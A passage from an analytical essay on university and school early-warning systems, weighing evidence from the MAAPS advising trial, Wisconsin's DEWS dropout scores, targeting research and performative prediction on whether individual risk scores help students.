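So MAAPS tested a package, and the risk score was at most one ingredient of it.

### The result after six years

*MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Ithaka S+R's final report, gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between all students assigned to treatment and all those assigned to control, whether or not they ever met the adviser. The effect includes students who ignored every email, as a university's own results would if it bought the programme. The outcomes come from a national database, so a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere counts as a graduate.

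| After six years | Control (5,092) | Treatment (4,945) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 70% | 70% | 0.692 |
| Persistence | 77% | 76% | 0.113 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the programme did nothing. Neither difference is close to remarkable.

The standard error of the graduation figure, roughly the typical size of its chance error, is a little under one point, so an average gain of more than two points is very unlikely. A gain of half a point, as in the example of a thousand students, is quite possible, and even a trial with 10,000 students would usually fail to detect it. A university might still think five more graduates per thousand students worth paying for, but it would be hard to justify an extra adviser per 150 students on that basis.

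Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the longer follow-up, judged the trial well conducted. It also disclosed that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the two-year results were out. The main outcomes were graduation and persistence after four and six years, which nobody had measured yet, so the late registration was not a serious weakness.

In a 2019 survey, students in the treatment group rated their overall satisfaction with advising at 4.1, compared with 3.7 in the control group, and were much more likely to say an adviser had contacted them at least twice to set up a meeting. Only about 8 per cent of students answered, so this is weak evidence about the rest.

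### The eleven universities

Ithaka S+R also estimated the effect at each university separately. It named only Georgia State and the University of California, Riverside, in these results, but readers can identify the other nine from their sample sizes.

| University | Students | Control group's graduation rate | Effect on graduation (points) | Effect on persistence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
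| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | +7 | +4 |
| UT Austin | 370 | 83% | +2 | −2 |
| Michigan State | 868 | 72% | +1 | −1 |
| Oregon State | 854 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Purdue | 908 | 82% | −1 | −3 |
| Central Florida | 974 | 77% | −1 | −1 |
| UC Riverside | 995 | 78% | −1 | −5 |
| Iowa State | 1,093 | 68% | −2 | −3 |
| Kansas | 1,082 | 62% | −2 | −1 |
| Ohio State | 934 | 59% | −2 | −1 |
| Arizona State | 995 | 69% | −4 | −2 |

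At Georgia State, 68 per cent of the treatment group graduated, compared with 61 per cent of the control group (p = 0.018), or about 34 extra graduates. At UC Riverside, persistence was 80 per cent with the programme and 85 per cent without it (p = 0.060), while graduation was about the same. No other effect was statistically significant.

The Riverside result is weak. It rests mostly on how many students were still enrolled without a degree in spring 2022: 38 in the control group and 20 in the treatment group. Riverside's attrition was also among the more uneven, with 56 students leaving the treatment sample and 37 leaving the control sample.

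The effect on persistence was negative at ten of the eleven universities, including Oregon State, where it was slightly below zero. If the programme made no difference, at least ten of eleven effects would be negative in only about one in 170 trials. But this pattern was spotted after the fact, which makes it weaker evidence, and most of the effects are tiny. Across all the universities, 353 control students and 307 treatment students were still enrolled without a degree after six years. The reason for the difference is unknown. Perhaps the advisers' attention led a few struggling students to give up sooner, or some of them may have been taking a term off.

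Persistence fell short most clearly among first-generation students, by two points (p = 0.005). But when Ithaka S+R tested whether the effect differed between first-generation and other students, the difference wasn't significant, so it acknowledged that the finding could be due to chance.

### How solid is Georgia State's seven points?

Ithaka S+R counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one of eleven universities would still pass that test on graduation is

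$$1 - 0.9^{11} \approx 0.69$$

So we should expect a success at one site even if the programme does nothing. Georgia State's p-value of 0.018 is well below 0.10, but if the programme had no effect, the chance that at least one of the eleven universities would have a p-value that low is still about 18 per cent. For Riverside's 0.060, the chance is 49 per cent. Ithaka S+R corrected for multiple comparisons in its results for subgroups of students, but not in its results for universities.

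The samples at each university were also small. With about 480 students in each group, the standard error is about 3 points, so the programme would have to raise graduation by about 8 points for a site to have a four-in-five chance of showing a significant gain. A site with a true gain of 3 points would usually show no significant gain, and if it did show one, the estimate would have to be at least 5 points. Significant gains in a trial like this therefore tend to be exaggerated, and seven points is probably too high even if the gain is real.

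As further support, Ithaka S+R compared the effect at Georgia State with the effect at the other ten universities and found a difference of 8 points, with a standard error of less than one point. That standard error must be wrong, because the effect at Georgia State alone has a standard error of 3 points, and subtracting another uncertain number can't make it more precise. With a standard error of a little over 3, the p-value for the difference is about 0.01, which is fairly low but again doesn't account for Georgia State having the best result of the eleven universities.

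There are better reasons to believe in the gain at Georgia State. The university designed the programme, so it was the likeliest place for it to work, and its students' grades improved much earlier. After one year, students in the treatment group there had a grade average 0.17 points higher on a scale that runs to 4.3 (p = 0.001), according to Ithaka S+R's interim report of 2019, and the gain was concentrated among students with lower grades. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the chance of a p-value that low at any of the eleven universities would be about 1 per cent. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021) found that after four years the grade gain was nearly unchanged at 0.16, and that treatment students had earned almost six extra credits, or about two courses. Their graduation rate was 4 percentage points higher at that stage, but the difference wasn't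 significant (p = 0.134).

These results all come from the same 964 students, so they don't confirm each other as separate studies would. If the lottery put more determined students in the treatment group, their grades, credits and graduation rate would all be higher from the first term on. Comparing the groups' test scores can't rule this out, because test scores are a poor measure of determination. But such an uneven draw would be rare. Georgia State's extra advising probably helped, by less than seven points.

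### Six years or four?

It is unclear whether Georgia State ran the programme for all six years, which is the usual explanation for its success. Ithaka S+R's summary gives 2022 as the end date there, but its later account of how advisers logged their work gives spring 2020, and Rossman and colleagues also gave 2020. If 2020 is right, Georgia State ran the programme for four years, one more than the other universities, which stopped after three when the grant ran out.

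Timing doesn't explain the first-year gains, because all eleven universities were running the programme then. Ithaka S+R's *Technical Supplement* to the interim report shows that Georgia State's gain in grades arose in the first year, with no detectable further gain in the second. But about four of the six extra credits came after the first year, so continued advising may have helped students earn those credits, which they need to graduate.

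The other universities provide a small test of the idea that gains need time to build up. After two and a half years, treatment students at Oregon State had 3.7 more credits (p = 0.10) and those at Purdue had slightly better grades (p = 0.09). Ithaka S+R suggested at the time that the effects might be accumulating. By the end of the fourth year, with the programme over, both gains had faded. They may have depended on continued advising, but I lean towards chance, given how many outcomes the researchers checked at each site.

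### Black students at Georgia State

Nearly all of the gain at Georgia State was among Black students. In the treatment group, their graduation rate was 70 per cent, against 55 per cent in the control group (p = 0.002), and their persistence was 11 points higher. Among all other students, 69 per cent of the treatment group and 68 per cent of the control group graduated. If the figures are right, the programme closed a 13-point gap in graduation rates between Black students and everyone else.

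That gap is surprising because the university had been reporting for some years that its minority students graduated at least as often as other students. Both claims can be true, since the trial covered only low-income and first-generation students, but there is still some tension between them.

Ithaka S+R added Black students as a subgroup for the 2021 report, after the universities' alliance began an initiative for them and asked about it. It hadn't planned this comparison from the start, and the six-year result follows up a pattern the researchers had already seen in the same students. But the result remains significant after correction for the number of subgroups, and the effect for Black students differs significantly from the effect for other students.

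The gain at Georgia State didn't extend to Black students elsewhere. Across all eleven universities, the graduation rate for Black students was 3 percentage points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, with a standard error of 5. Georgia State supplied a third of these students, so the effect at the other ten must have been around zero or slightly negative.

Ithaka S+R suggested that Black students at Georgia State benefited more because they got more of the programme. The advisers' logs show that they had only about a tenth more contact, which seems too small a difference to explain a gain of fifteen points instead of one. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses the same logs to study how the advisers made decisions.

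### Why it fell flat elsewhere

The other universities struggled to run the programme. Eight kept each student's departmental adviser and added a MAAPS adviser. Departmental advisers questioned why the new ones were needed, and students preferred the adviser they already had. At four universities, between a third and a half of the treatment group hadn't met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Six universities lost advisers, which pushed caseloads well above 150. A few had no working alert system in the first half of the trial, and one team described "hunting and gathering" alerts from several offices. The spreadsheet for planning degrees was so awkward that 38 per cent of the treatment group never had an adviser use it with them. The pandemic then disrupted the last two and a half years.

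All this would weaken the effect of a good programme, but it doesn't quite explain the pattern. Ithaka S+R scored each university on 14 criteria, such as caseloads of at most 160 and prompt responses to alerts. Georgia State met 12 or 13 of them, but so did two other universities, and neither had a significant gain in graduation. Georgia State's advisers didn't contact students more often than the advisers at those two did.

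Ithaka S+R thought Georgia State did better because of the quality of its alerts, data tools and support services. This is the trial's best argument for the software, but it is a guess about one university out of eleven, and Georgia State differed from the others in many ways.

### Seven points on top of what?

The control group at Georgia State already had the alerts and advisers from the 2012 reform, and the treatment group had a more intensive version. The seven-point gain therefore came from adding more to the Georgia State model. The trial can't show what the model itself achieved or how much of the long rise in graduation came from it.

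People who cite the trial often miss that the average gain in graduation across all eleven universities was zero. Burning Glass Institute's *Programs That Make a Difference* (2026), written in partnership with Renick's institute, presents the trial as a test of the Georgia State advising model that found a seven-point gain "overall", and doesn't mention the other ten universities. Renick's slides list all eleven but give results only for Georgia State. A dean who read either would reasonably expect seven more graduates per hundred students.

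### iPASS and the registration hold

A second American trial, with 8,011 students at three colleges, tested an enhanced version of iPASS (Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success), a family of tools that combine degree planning, alerts and advising records. All the students had access to iPASS, but for the treatment group the colleges made more use of the technology and pushed harder to get students to see an adviser.

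The enhanced version of iPASS did not improve students' academic results. Both groups had the standard version, so this shows only that doing more of it didn't help, and isn't evidence that iPASS is useless.

At one college, students in the treatment group earned fewer credits, probably because of a registration hold. A hold stops students from signing up for next term's courses until they have met an adviser. Holds are effective at getting students to these meetings, and some MAAPS universities used them for that reason. But students who are slow to make the appointment register late, when the convenient classes may be full, and those who have to fit classes around work could easily end up taking one course fewer. So a hold can harm a student who was flagged by mistake, even if the meeting goes well.

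### A trial in schools

Faria and colleagues reported the most encouraging trial in 2017. It covered 73 American high schools, about half of which were chosen by lottery to adopt an early-warning system for students in their first two years. After one year, 10 per cent of students in those schools were chronically absent, compared with 14 per cent in the others, and 21 per cent had failed a course, compared with 26 per cent. The system made no detectable difference to suspensions or to the share of students with low grade averages.

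Schools have advantages over universities. Attendance is compulsory, staff see the students every day, and they can phone a parent. The flags were also simple, such as missing a tenth of school days or failing a course, and it is easy to tell what a student flagged for absence needs to do. Since attendance is both the warning sign and the outcome, it may also be easier to improve than graduation, which the trial was too short to measure.

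Georgia State has had similar success with narrow problems. Renick's slides include a randomised trial of chatbot text messages to continuing students. The number who started term with an unpaid balance fell by 49 per cent, and the number who met an adviser within a week of being contacted rose by 28.5 per cent. The slides don't give group sizes, and neither outcome is retention, but paying a bill is a specific task that a message can prompt.

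### The score or the adviser?

The MAAPS trial can't show whether a university that wants to copy Georgia State should buy better predictions or hire more advisers, because treatment students got more of an adviser's time, a degree plan and closer attention to alerts all at once. The school trial likewise tested flags together with the staff's response to them. In iPASS both groups had the software, so that trial didn't test the effect of having it.

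Two other experiments come closer, because each changed mainly one thing. In a trial at a large Dutch university, Plak and colleagues compared ordinary counselling with counselling informed by a risk estimate for each student. The estimates were good at identifying first-year students who went on to drop out, but dropout didn't fall and grades didn't improve. Counsellors who know which students are at risk still need a way to help them, which the Dutch system didn't provide.

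The English trials compared ways of contacting students who had been flagged as at risk. TASO, a centre that collects evidence on what helps students get into and through university, worked with Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, which both identified these students from records of their engagement. Some students got an email and others got an email and a phone call. The call made no measurable difference to their later engagement, though some students were glad of it. A single phone call is much less support than sustained advising from someone with 150 students, so these trials provide little evidence on whether such advising works.

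## Whether an individual risk score adds anything

The counsellors in the Dutch trial had good risk estimates, but they retained no more students than colleagues without the estimates. An accurate score can be of little use if the university could have found the same students more cheaply, or if the students at highest risk aren't the ones help would keep enrolled. No university seems to have published enough data to test either possibility. The best-documented case is a system for schools, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS).

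DEWS had the same parts as a university's system: a model fitted to past students' records, a cut-off, and staff who could act on a flag or ignore it. It ran statewide for about a decade, so researchers could follow flagged students to graduation. The state also gave outside researchers its data and models, which vendors of university systems rarely do.

### How DEWS worked

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to raise graduation rates and narrow the gaps between groups. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes a score from 0 to 100 for each student in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. The score is the estimated chance that the student will finish high school within four years of starting it, so a high score means a low risk. The inputs were the student's attendance,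 suspensions, changes of school and state test results from the previous year, along with their school and demographic details, including race.

Every year, the department refitted the models to the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. It also gave each score a margin of error, about three points for most students. A student was labelled high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. With a three-point margin, a score of 70 meant high risk, 77 moderate and 85 low. About 11 per cent of students were labelled high risk and 6 per cent moderate.

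School counsellors mainly used the labels to sort students entering grade 9. The department advised them to start with the high-risk group but didn't require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help students then received.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. The AUROC was 0.80, close to what Glandorf and colleagues got at Irvine after one year of university. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk and just under 70 per cent of high-risk students.

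The scores were badly calibrated and underestimated students' chances of graduating. But students with lower scores did graduate less often, and a counsellor working down a list relies on the order. Perdomo and colleagues found the order less fair when they compared students of different races. More than two-thirds of the students labelled high-risk still graduated on time. Some may have done so because of the help they got, but most were probably false alarms.

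### Students on either side of the cut-off

Students labelled high-risk were already less likely to graduate, so comparing them directly with other students would make the system look harmful. The comparison at Purdue was misleading in the opposite direction and made Course Signals look very effective. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing only students just above and just below a cut-off.

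Suppose two students score 75.4 and 75.6, each with a margin of error of three points. Adding the margin gives 78.4 and 78.6, so the first student is labeled high risk and the second moderate risk. A difference of 0.2 points means almost nothing about the students. If students just below the cutoff between the two labels graduate noticeably more often than students just above it, the most likely reason is the label and whatever the school did because of it.

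In practice the researcher fits a line on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap where they meet it. If $u$ is the score plus the margin, as a fraction, and $H$ is 1 for students with the high-risk label and 0 for the others, the model is

$$\text{graduated} = \alpha + \tau H + \beta(u - 0.785) + \gamma H(u - 0.785) + \text{error}$$

The terms with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ allow graduation to rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the cut-off, and $\tau$ is the jump there. Perdomo and colleagues used students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

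| Change of label | Students | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If every student labeled high-risk gained that much, the state would have around 340 more graduates a year, raising its graduation rate by half a point. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

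The estimate is imprecise because it uses only the 1,888 students, out of 215,000, who were close to the upper cut-off. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points, which few school interventions achieve, for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

The comparison also measures only the effect of the label. Counsellors who read the scores and ignored the labels would have treated students scoring 75.4 and 75.6 alike, so the comparison would have found no effect even if the scores were very useful. To catch such effects, Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether DEWS scores improved a prediction of graduation based on everything else in the record. That test couldn't rule out zero effect either. Neither test covers students far from the cut-off, such as one with a score of 30, for whom a flag might matter more or less.

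In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores and told school districts it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. Perdomo and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of a computing conference in 2025.

### Flagging schools instead of students

The more provocative part of the study is about whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student to decide who should get help, assuming the help worked.

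Perdomo and colleagues trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One used all the data, including each student's attendance, test scores, race and gender. The other used only data about the student's surroundings, such as school size, the school's average maths score and the district's median income. The researchers then took the 11 per cent of students each model ranked as highest risk, to match the share labelled high-risk in DEWS.

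| | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | about 1.1 | about 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model picked students who were somewhat less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to the number of extra graduates. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, the gain is the same whether that chance starts at 61 per cent or 68 per cent. Help is wasted only on students who are almost certain to graduate anyway, and neither list had many of them.

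This works in Wisconsin because its school districts are so segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Ranking schools also allows help that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that this made the school-level approach "much more actionable". Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union added that using aggregate data can also protect students' privacy and civil rights.

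The argument assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevents one in ten dropouts, helping 100 students from the individual list would produce 3.9 extra graduates, about a fifth more than the 3.2 from helping 100 students on the school list. The regression discontinuity can't show which assumption is right, since it gives only weak evidence that help works at all.

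Ranking schools also overlooks struggling students in successful schools. A tenth of the students in the test were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that staff at those schools have fewer students in trouble and more time for each. That is plausible, but nobody recorded whether these students got that time.

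### What changes on a single campus

Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their results to places with a different social geography. A university's social geography is very different, because its students share one campus, one budget and one set of advisers.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, worked out when the group approach wins. In their model an agency can pay for predictions and help the worst-off individuals, or skip the predictions and spend the money on the worst-off groups. Suppose it picks groups and helps everyone in them. If the groups are spread evenly around the average, the benefit is at least

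$$B\,\frac{\delta}{c}\left(1 - \bar\rho + g\,\bar\rho\,(1 - B/C)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the budget, $c$ the cost of helping one person, $\delta$ the benefit to someone who needs help, $\bar\rho$ the share of people who don't need it, and $C$ the cost of helping everyone. The important quantity is $g$, which measures how much the groups differ. Suppose 80 per cent of students don't need help and the budget covers a fifth of all students. If the groups are all alike, $g$ is zero and 20 per cent of the help reaches students who need it, the same as if students were chosen at random. If the neediest group has twice the average share of students in need and the least needy has none, $g$ is 0.25 and 36 per cent of the help reaches students who need it.

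Predicting individual risk therefore works better than choosing whole groups only when the groups are similar and the budget is large. Shirali and colleagues applied the model to family incomes in real school districts, assuming that predictions used up a fifth of the budget. Choosing districts worked better than choosing individuals in greater Los Angeles and New York State, where districts are very unequal, but worse in Utah, where they are much more equal.

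A campus is probably more like Utah. Admissions offices have already selected students with fairly similar records, and most of the differences that made Wisconsin's schools so easy to rank aren't found within a single university. Some groups of students still differ greatly, though. At Georgia State, poor results among nursing majors and in introductory maths led to reforms that needed no individual scores. But an adviser who learns that a class is doing badly still has to decide which of its students to call.

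*Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) simulated caseworkers going door to door and found that individual risk scores led them to more homes at risk of eviction in the same time than targeting by neighbourhood did. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) examined why this contradicts Shirali and colleagues' results on schools. One reason is that Shirali and colleagues assume that someone local, such as a head teacher, knows who is doing well and can skip them, whereas a caseworker knocking on every door in a street doesn't know this. Another is that eviction risk in St Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States, was spread more widely across neighbourhoods than Mashiat, Fowler and Das had expected.

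An adviser with 300 students is in a position more like the caseworker's than the head teacher's, so Wisconsin's lesson about group data doesn't apply well to a single campus. It might apply to a state deciding which of its colleges should get money for more advisers.

### High risk and high benefit

Even if a campus needs individual data, a risk score could be the wrong way to use them. An adviser might, for example, have time for only one of three students.

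| Student | Risk of leaving without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

A system that ranks students by risk puts Anna first, and the adviser gains one point by choosing her. Anna may have already accepted a job in another city, or may need far more money than the university can offer. Choosing Ben would gain ten points, and Carla was going to stay anyway. Picking a name at random would gain 3.7 points on average, so in this example a perfectly accurate risk score does worse than random choice.

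A risk score estimates what will happen to a student without extra help. The benefit of help is the difference between a student's outcomes with and without it. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same student, so old records can't show the benefit directly, however many predictors a model has. The clearest way to learn who benefits is to run a randomised trial and compare the effect across different kinds of student.

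Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, did this with reminders about student aid at the community colleges of the City University of New York. American students have to renew their federal aid application every year, and the colleges wanted them to do it by a priority deadline of 30 June. In 2017 a random half of 25,167 students at three colleges got extra texts and emails. In 2018, 86 per cent of 40,638 students at five colleges got them. The control groups got only the colleges' usual emails.

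The reminders raised the share of students who applied on time from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017, a gain of 6.4 points, and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018, a gain of 12.1. Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Because the lottery had put every kind of student in both groups, they could estimate the gain for any half. They fitted their models to nine-tenths of the students and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been used for testing.

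| Half of the students who get a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without one | less than a third |
| Chosen at random | half |
| Largest benefit, estimated by machine learning directly | about 68% |
| Largest benefit, estimated from a simple model that favours the middle | about 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to apply, as an early-warning system would, was clearly worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because students who are unlikely to apply are also unlikely to be persuaded by a reminder.

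The simple model that did best assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.5, a student with a 50 per cent chance of applying rises to 60 per cent, one at 5 per cent rises to about 7, and one at 95 per cent rises to just under 97. Students in the middle gain the most because they are close to a decision either way.

The New York result shows that a university can't assume the students at highest risk will benefit most, but not that advisers should always call students in the middle of the list. Filling in a form on time is a small task, and a reminder is a small push. More intensive help may do most for students in deeper trouble, as the first-year grades at Georgia State suggest. Reminders are also cheap enough for the colleges to send to everyone, while advisers don't have time to help every student.

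### Better predictions or more advisers

Suppose that a university does want to reach the students at highest risk. It can spend money on a better model or on reaching more people with the one it has. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from reaching slightly more people}}{\text{gain from slightly better predictions}}$$

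The ratio compares the gain from a percentage point of extra capacity with the gain from a percentage point of $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, which runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off people whom the programme reaches. When the ratio is above 1, extra capacity gives the larger gain. The planner should then pay for capacity unless the cost of a point of capacity, divided by the cost of a point of $R^2$, exceeds the ratio.

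They proved that, for data that follow a bell curve, the ratio is above 1 over most of the range where real programmes operate. This holds, for instance, when $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the programme has room for no more people than it is trying to find. Better prediction matters most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there is just enough room for everyone in need.

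Their formula can be applied to a university with 1,000 new students, 200 of whom will leave, advisers who can see 200 students, and a model with an $R^2$ of 0.2. The advisers would see about 81 of the 200 leavers. Raising $R^2$ to 0.3 would bring that to about 93, while seeing 100 more students with the old model would bring it to about 109. The extra capacity reaches more than twice as many additional leavers as the better model, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than about 2.4 times as much. It could easily cost that much more, because advisers are paid every year and a model may need only some maintenance.

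Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found much the same pattern in the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, where the aim was to predict who would be out of work for more than a year. Their model had an $R^2$ of only 0.15. They compared it with a decision tree four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The tree found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the long-term unemployed than the model did. An employment office could make up the difference by seeing a few more people, and its caseworkers could understand the rule they were using.

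A university could make the same comparison by testing its risk score against a simple rule about grades and credits. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) mentions such a rule, a warning when a student's grade average falls below some level, and suggests that machine learning might find patterns that staff would miss. It might, but the vendor should show how many more of the students who drop out would be identified by the score than by the rule.

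Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, with Emily Aiken, later simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026). Surveying a household to find out how poor it is costs $13 there, and the payment is $100. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, the best plan was to expand surveys and payments together. Giving more weight to the very poorest made it better to spend much of the early budget on surveys. The data and prices were the same, so the value of prediction depended on what the programme was for. A dean who wants to keep as many students as possible may need a different system from one who wants to reach those in the worst trouble.

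Waiting for better predictions also has a downside. Glandorf and colleagues' model was much more accurate after two years than after one term. But *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows with a mathematical model that as predictions about individuals improve over time, the ranking of those individuals can get worse, especially where inequality is high, and a planner deciding whom to help can do less good.

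In all of this theory, a student counts as a success once the programme reaches them. This assumes that being reached helps and that false alarms do no harm. The advising trials cast doubt on the first assumption, and the second is at best untested for students who learn that a computer expects them to fail.

### Some ranking is unavoidable

Defenders of risk scores reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an adviser with 300 students and limited time has to choose whom to call first. Without a score, the adviser will rely on memory, office visits or alphabetical order, none of which is obviously fairer or more accurate than a score.

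Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026) make the case for individual risk scores in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, which describes a voluntary statewide system for schools. They suggest that many dropout programmes have had disappointing results because the programmes spread help over a whole school or missed students who were quietly in trouble. Principals said the scores let them "target interventions to those kids that need it most". Staff at small schools found the scores useful even though they mostly knew their students well already.

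Clausen and colleagues' evidence on graduation is weaker. Students who received a score were three percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students who didn't, but schools chose whether to use the system and sometimes which students to score, so they don't claim that the scores caused the difference. Clausen also works for the state office that built the system. In their survey, which few people answered, 39 per cent of the schools using the system said they didn't use any data to decide on help. If that is right, many schools had a ranking but weren't acting on it.

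The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gave a different defence, that an individual system can show what kind of help a student needs. If a student is at high risk and has low attendance, the school can work on attendance. This is sensible, but the useful information is the attendance record. DEWS rated attendance separately, marking anyone who had missed more than 20 days as high risk, and a school can apply that rule without a statistical model.

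The defenders are right that somebody has to get help first, and a single campus needs some individual information to decide who. But that doesn't mean the students at highest risk should come first. Glandorf and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which a cheap model makes a rough first selection and staff then look closely at those students.

By Wisconsin's figures, about 830 of every 1,000 students would get a low-risk label, and roughly 25 of those would fail to graduate on time. A counsellor could set the 830 aside at first and look closely at the other 170, asking what is wrong and whether the school can help. That would still miss more than a third of the students who drop out or finish late, so the counsellor would need another way to find them.

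## When a risk label helps to cause the outcome

Ranking students by risk can change that risk, though staff who do the ranking usually assume it doesn't. Suppose the system flags Ruth, the invented political science student, her lecturers stop expecting much of her, and she leaves. The university will record the prediction as correct, even if the flag helped cause her to leave.

Researchers call a prediction self-fulfilling if it helps to cause the outcome it predicts, and self-defeating if it helps to prevent that outcome. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction fulfils itself when people find it credible and act on it in a setting where their action can bring the outcome about. At a university this could happen in four ways:

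- Staff expect less of a flagged student, or steer the student to an easier course.
- The student hears about the risk and loses heart.
- The university spends less effort on flagged students, or pushes them out.
- The developer refits the model to outcomes that earlier flags helped to cause, and the next model repeats the error.

### A harmful model that looks right

Suppose 1,000 students each have a 20 per cent risk of leaving if the university treats them like everyone else. The model scores them at 40 per cent, perhaps because its data come from years when a fee, since abolished, drove out many similar students. The system flags anyone above 30 per cent. Staff give up on the flagged students, and 400 leave instead of 200. The model will then appear well calibrated, because 40 per cent of the students it scored at 40 per cent left.

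Suppose another 1,000 students really do have a 40 per cent risk of leaving, and the model scores them correctly. Advisers help them, and only 250 leave. The same check, which compares predicted and actual departure rates, now makes the model look 15 percentage points too pessimistic.

| What staff do after the flag | Risk without a flag | Risk score | Share who leave | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
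| Write the students off | 20% | 40% | 40% | looks perfect |
| Help them | 40% | 40% | 25% | looks 15 points off |
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% | looks perfect |

The university can't distinguish the harmful system from the one that everybody ignores, and the only useful system looks broken.

Refitting the model doesn't fix this. Of the students whom staff wrote off, 40 per cent left, so the new model gives similar students a score of 40 again. Of the students who got help, 25 per cent left, so the new model puts similar students below the threshold. These students are no longer flagged or helped, and 40 per cent of them leave. The next refit then flags students like them again.

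### Where refitting ends up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, whether that makes the prediction true or false. The worry is much older. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview of the field, traces it back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that people's reactions to an authoritative economic forecast would always make it wrong.

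Perdomo and his colleagues call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the outcomes that follow from its own use gives the same model back:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is a model, $D(\theta^*)$ is the data that arise once people use the model $\theta^*$, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. For the students whom staff gave up on, scores of 40 and 20 are both stable in this sense, but a score of 20 would not have led to a flag or bad treatment. The university happened to get the accurate prediction that led to 200 students losing their places. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that this framework leaves out the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't express the effect of introducing one.

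No single score is accurate for the students who got help. If their score is above 30, they get help and 25 per cent leave. If it is below 30, they get none and 40 per cent leave. The older argument that an accurate forecast must exist assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the forecast, but here they jump at the threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way round this, found by Farina and Perdomo, in which a model that learns gradually settles on a mixture of predictions. In this example, the score would hover around 30 and the university would flag these students in about two years out of three. On average 30 per cent would leave, as predicted, but the university would have kept more of them with the model whose predictions looked 15 points too high. The method also takes many rounds of refitting, and a university gets only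 one new set of outcomes a year.

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however people react to the predictions, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

Refitting a model on students it has already labelled could plausibly cause harm, but no published study seems to have followed this loop at a university. The conditions for it are fairly common. Wisconsin refitted its school models every year, so the data must eventually have included students the models had labelled. However, the comparison of students on either side of the cut-off couldn't establish that the labels changed anything.

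### Better rankings from worse treatment

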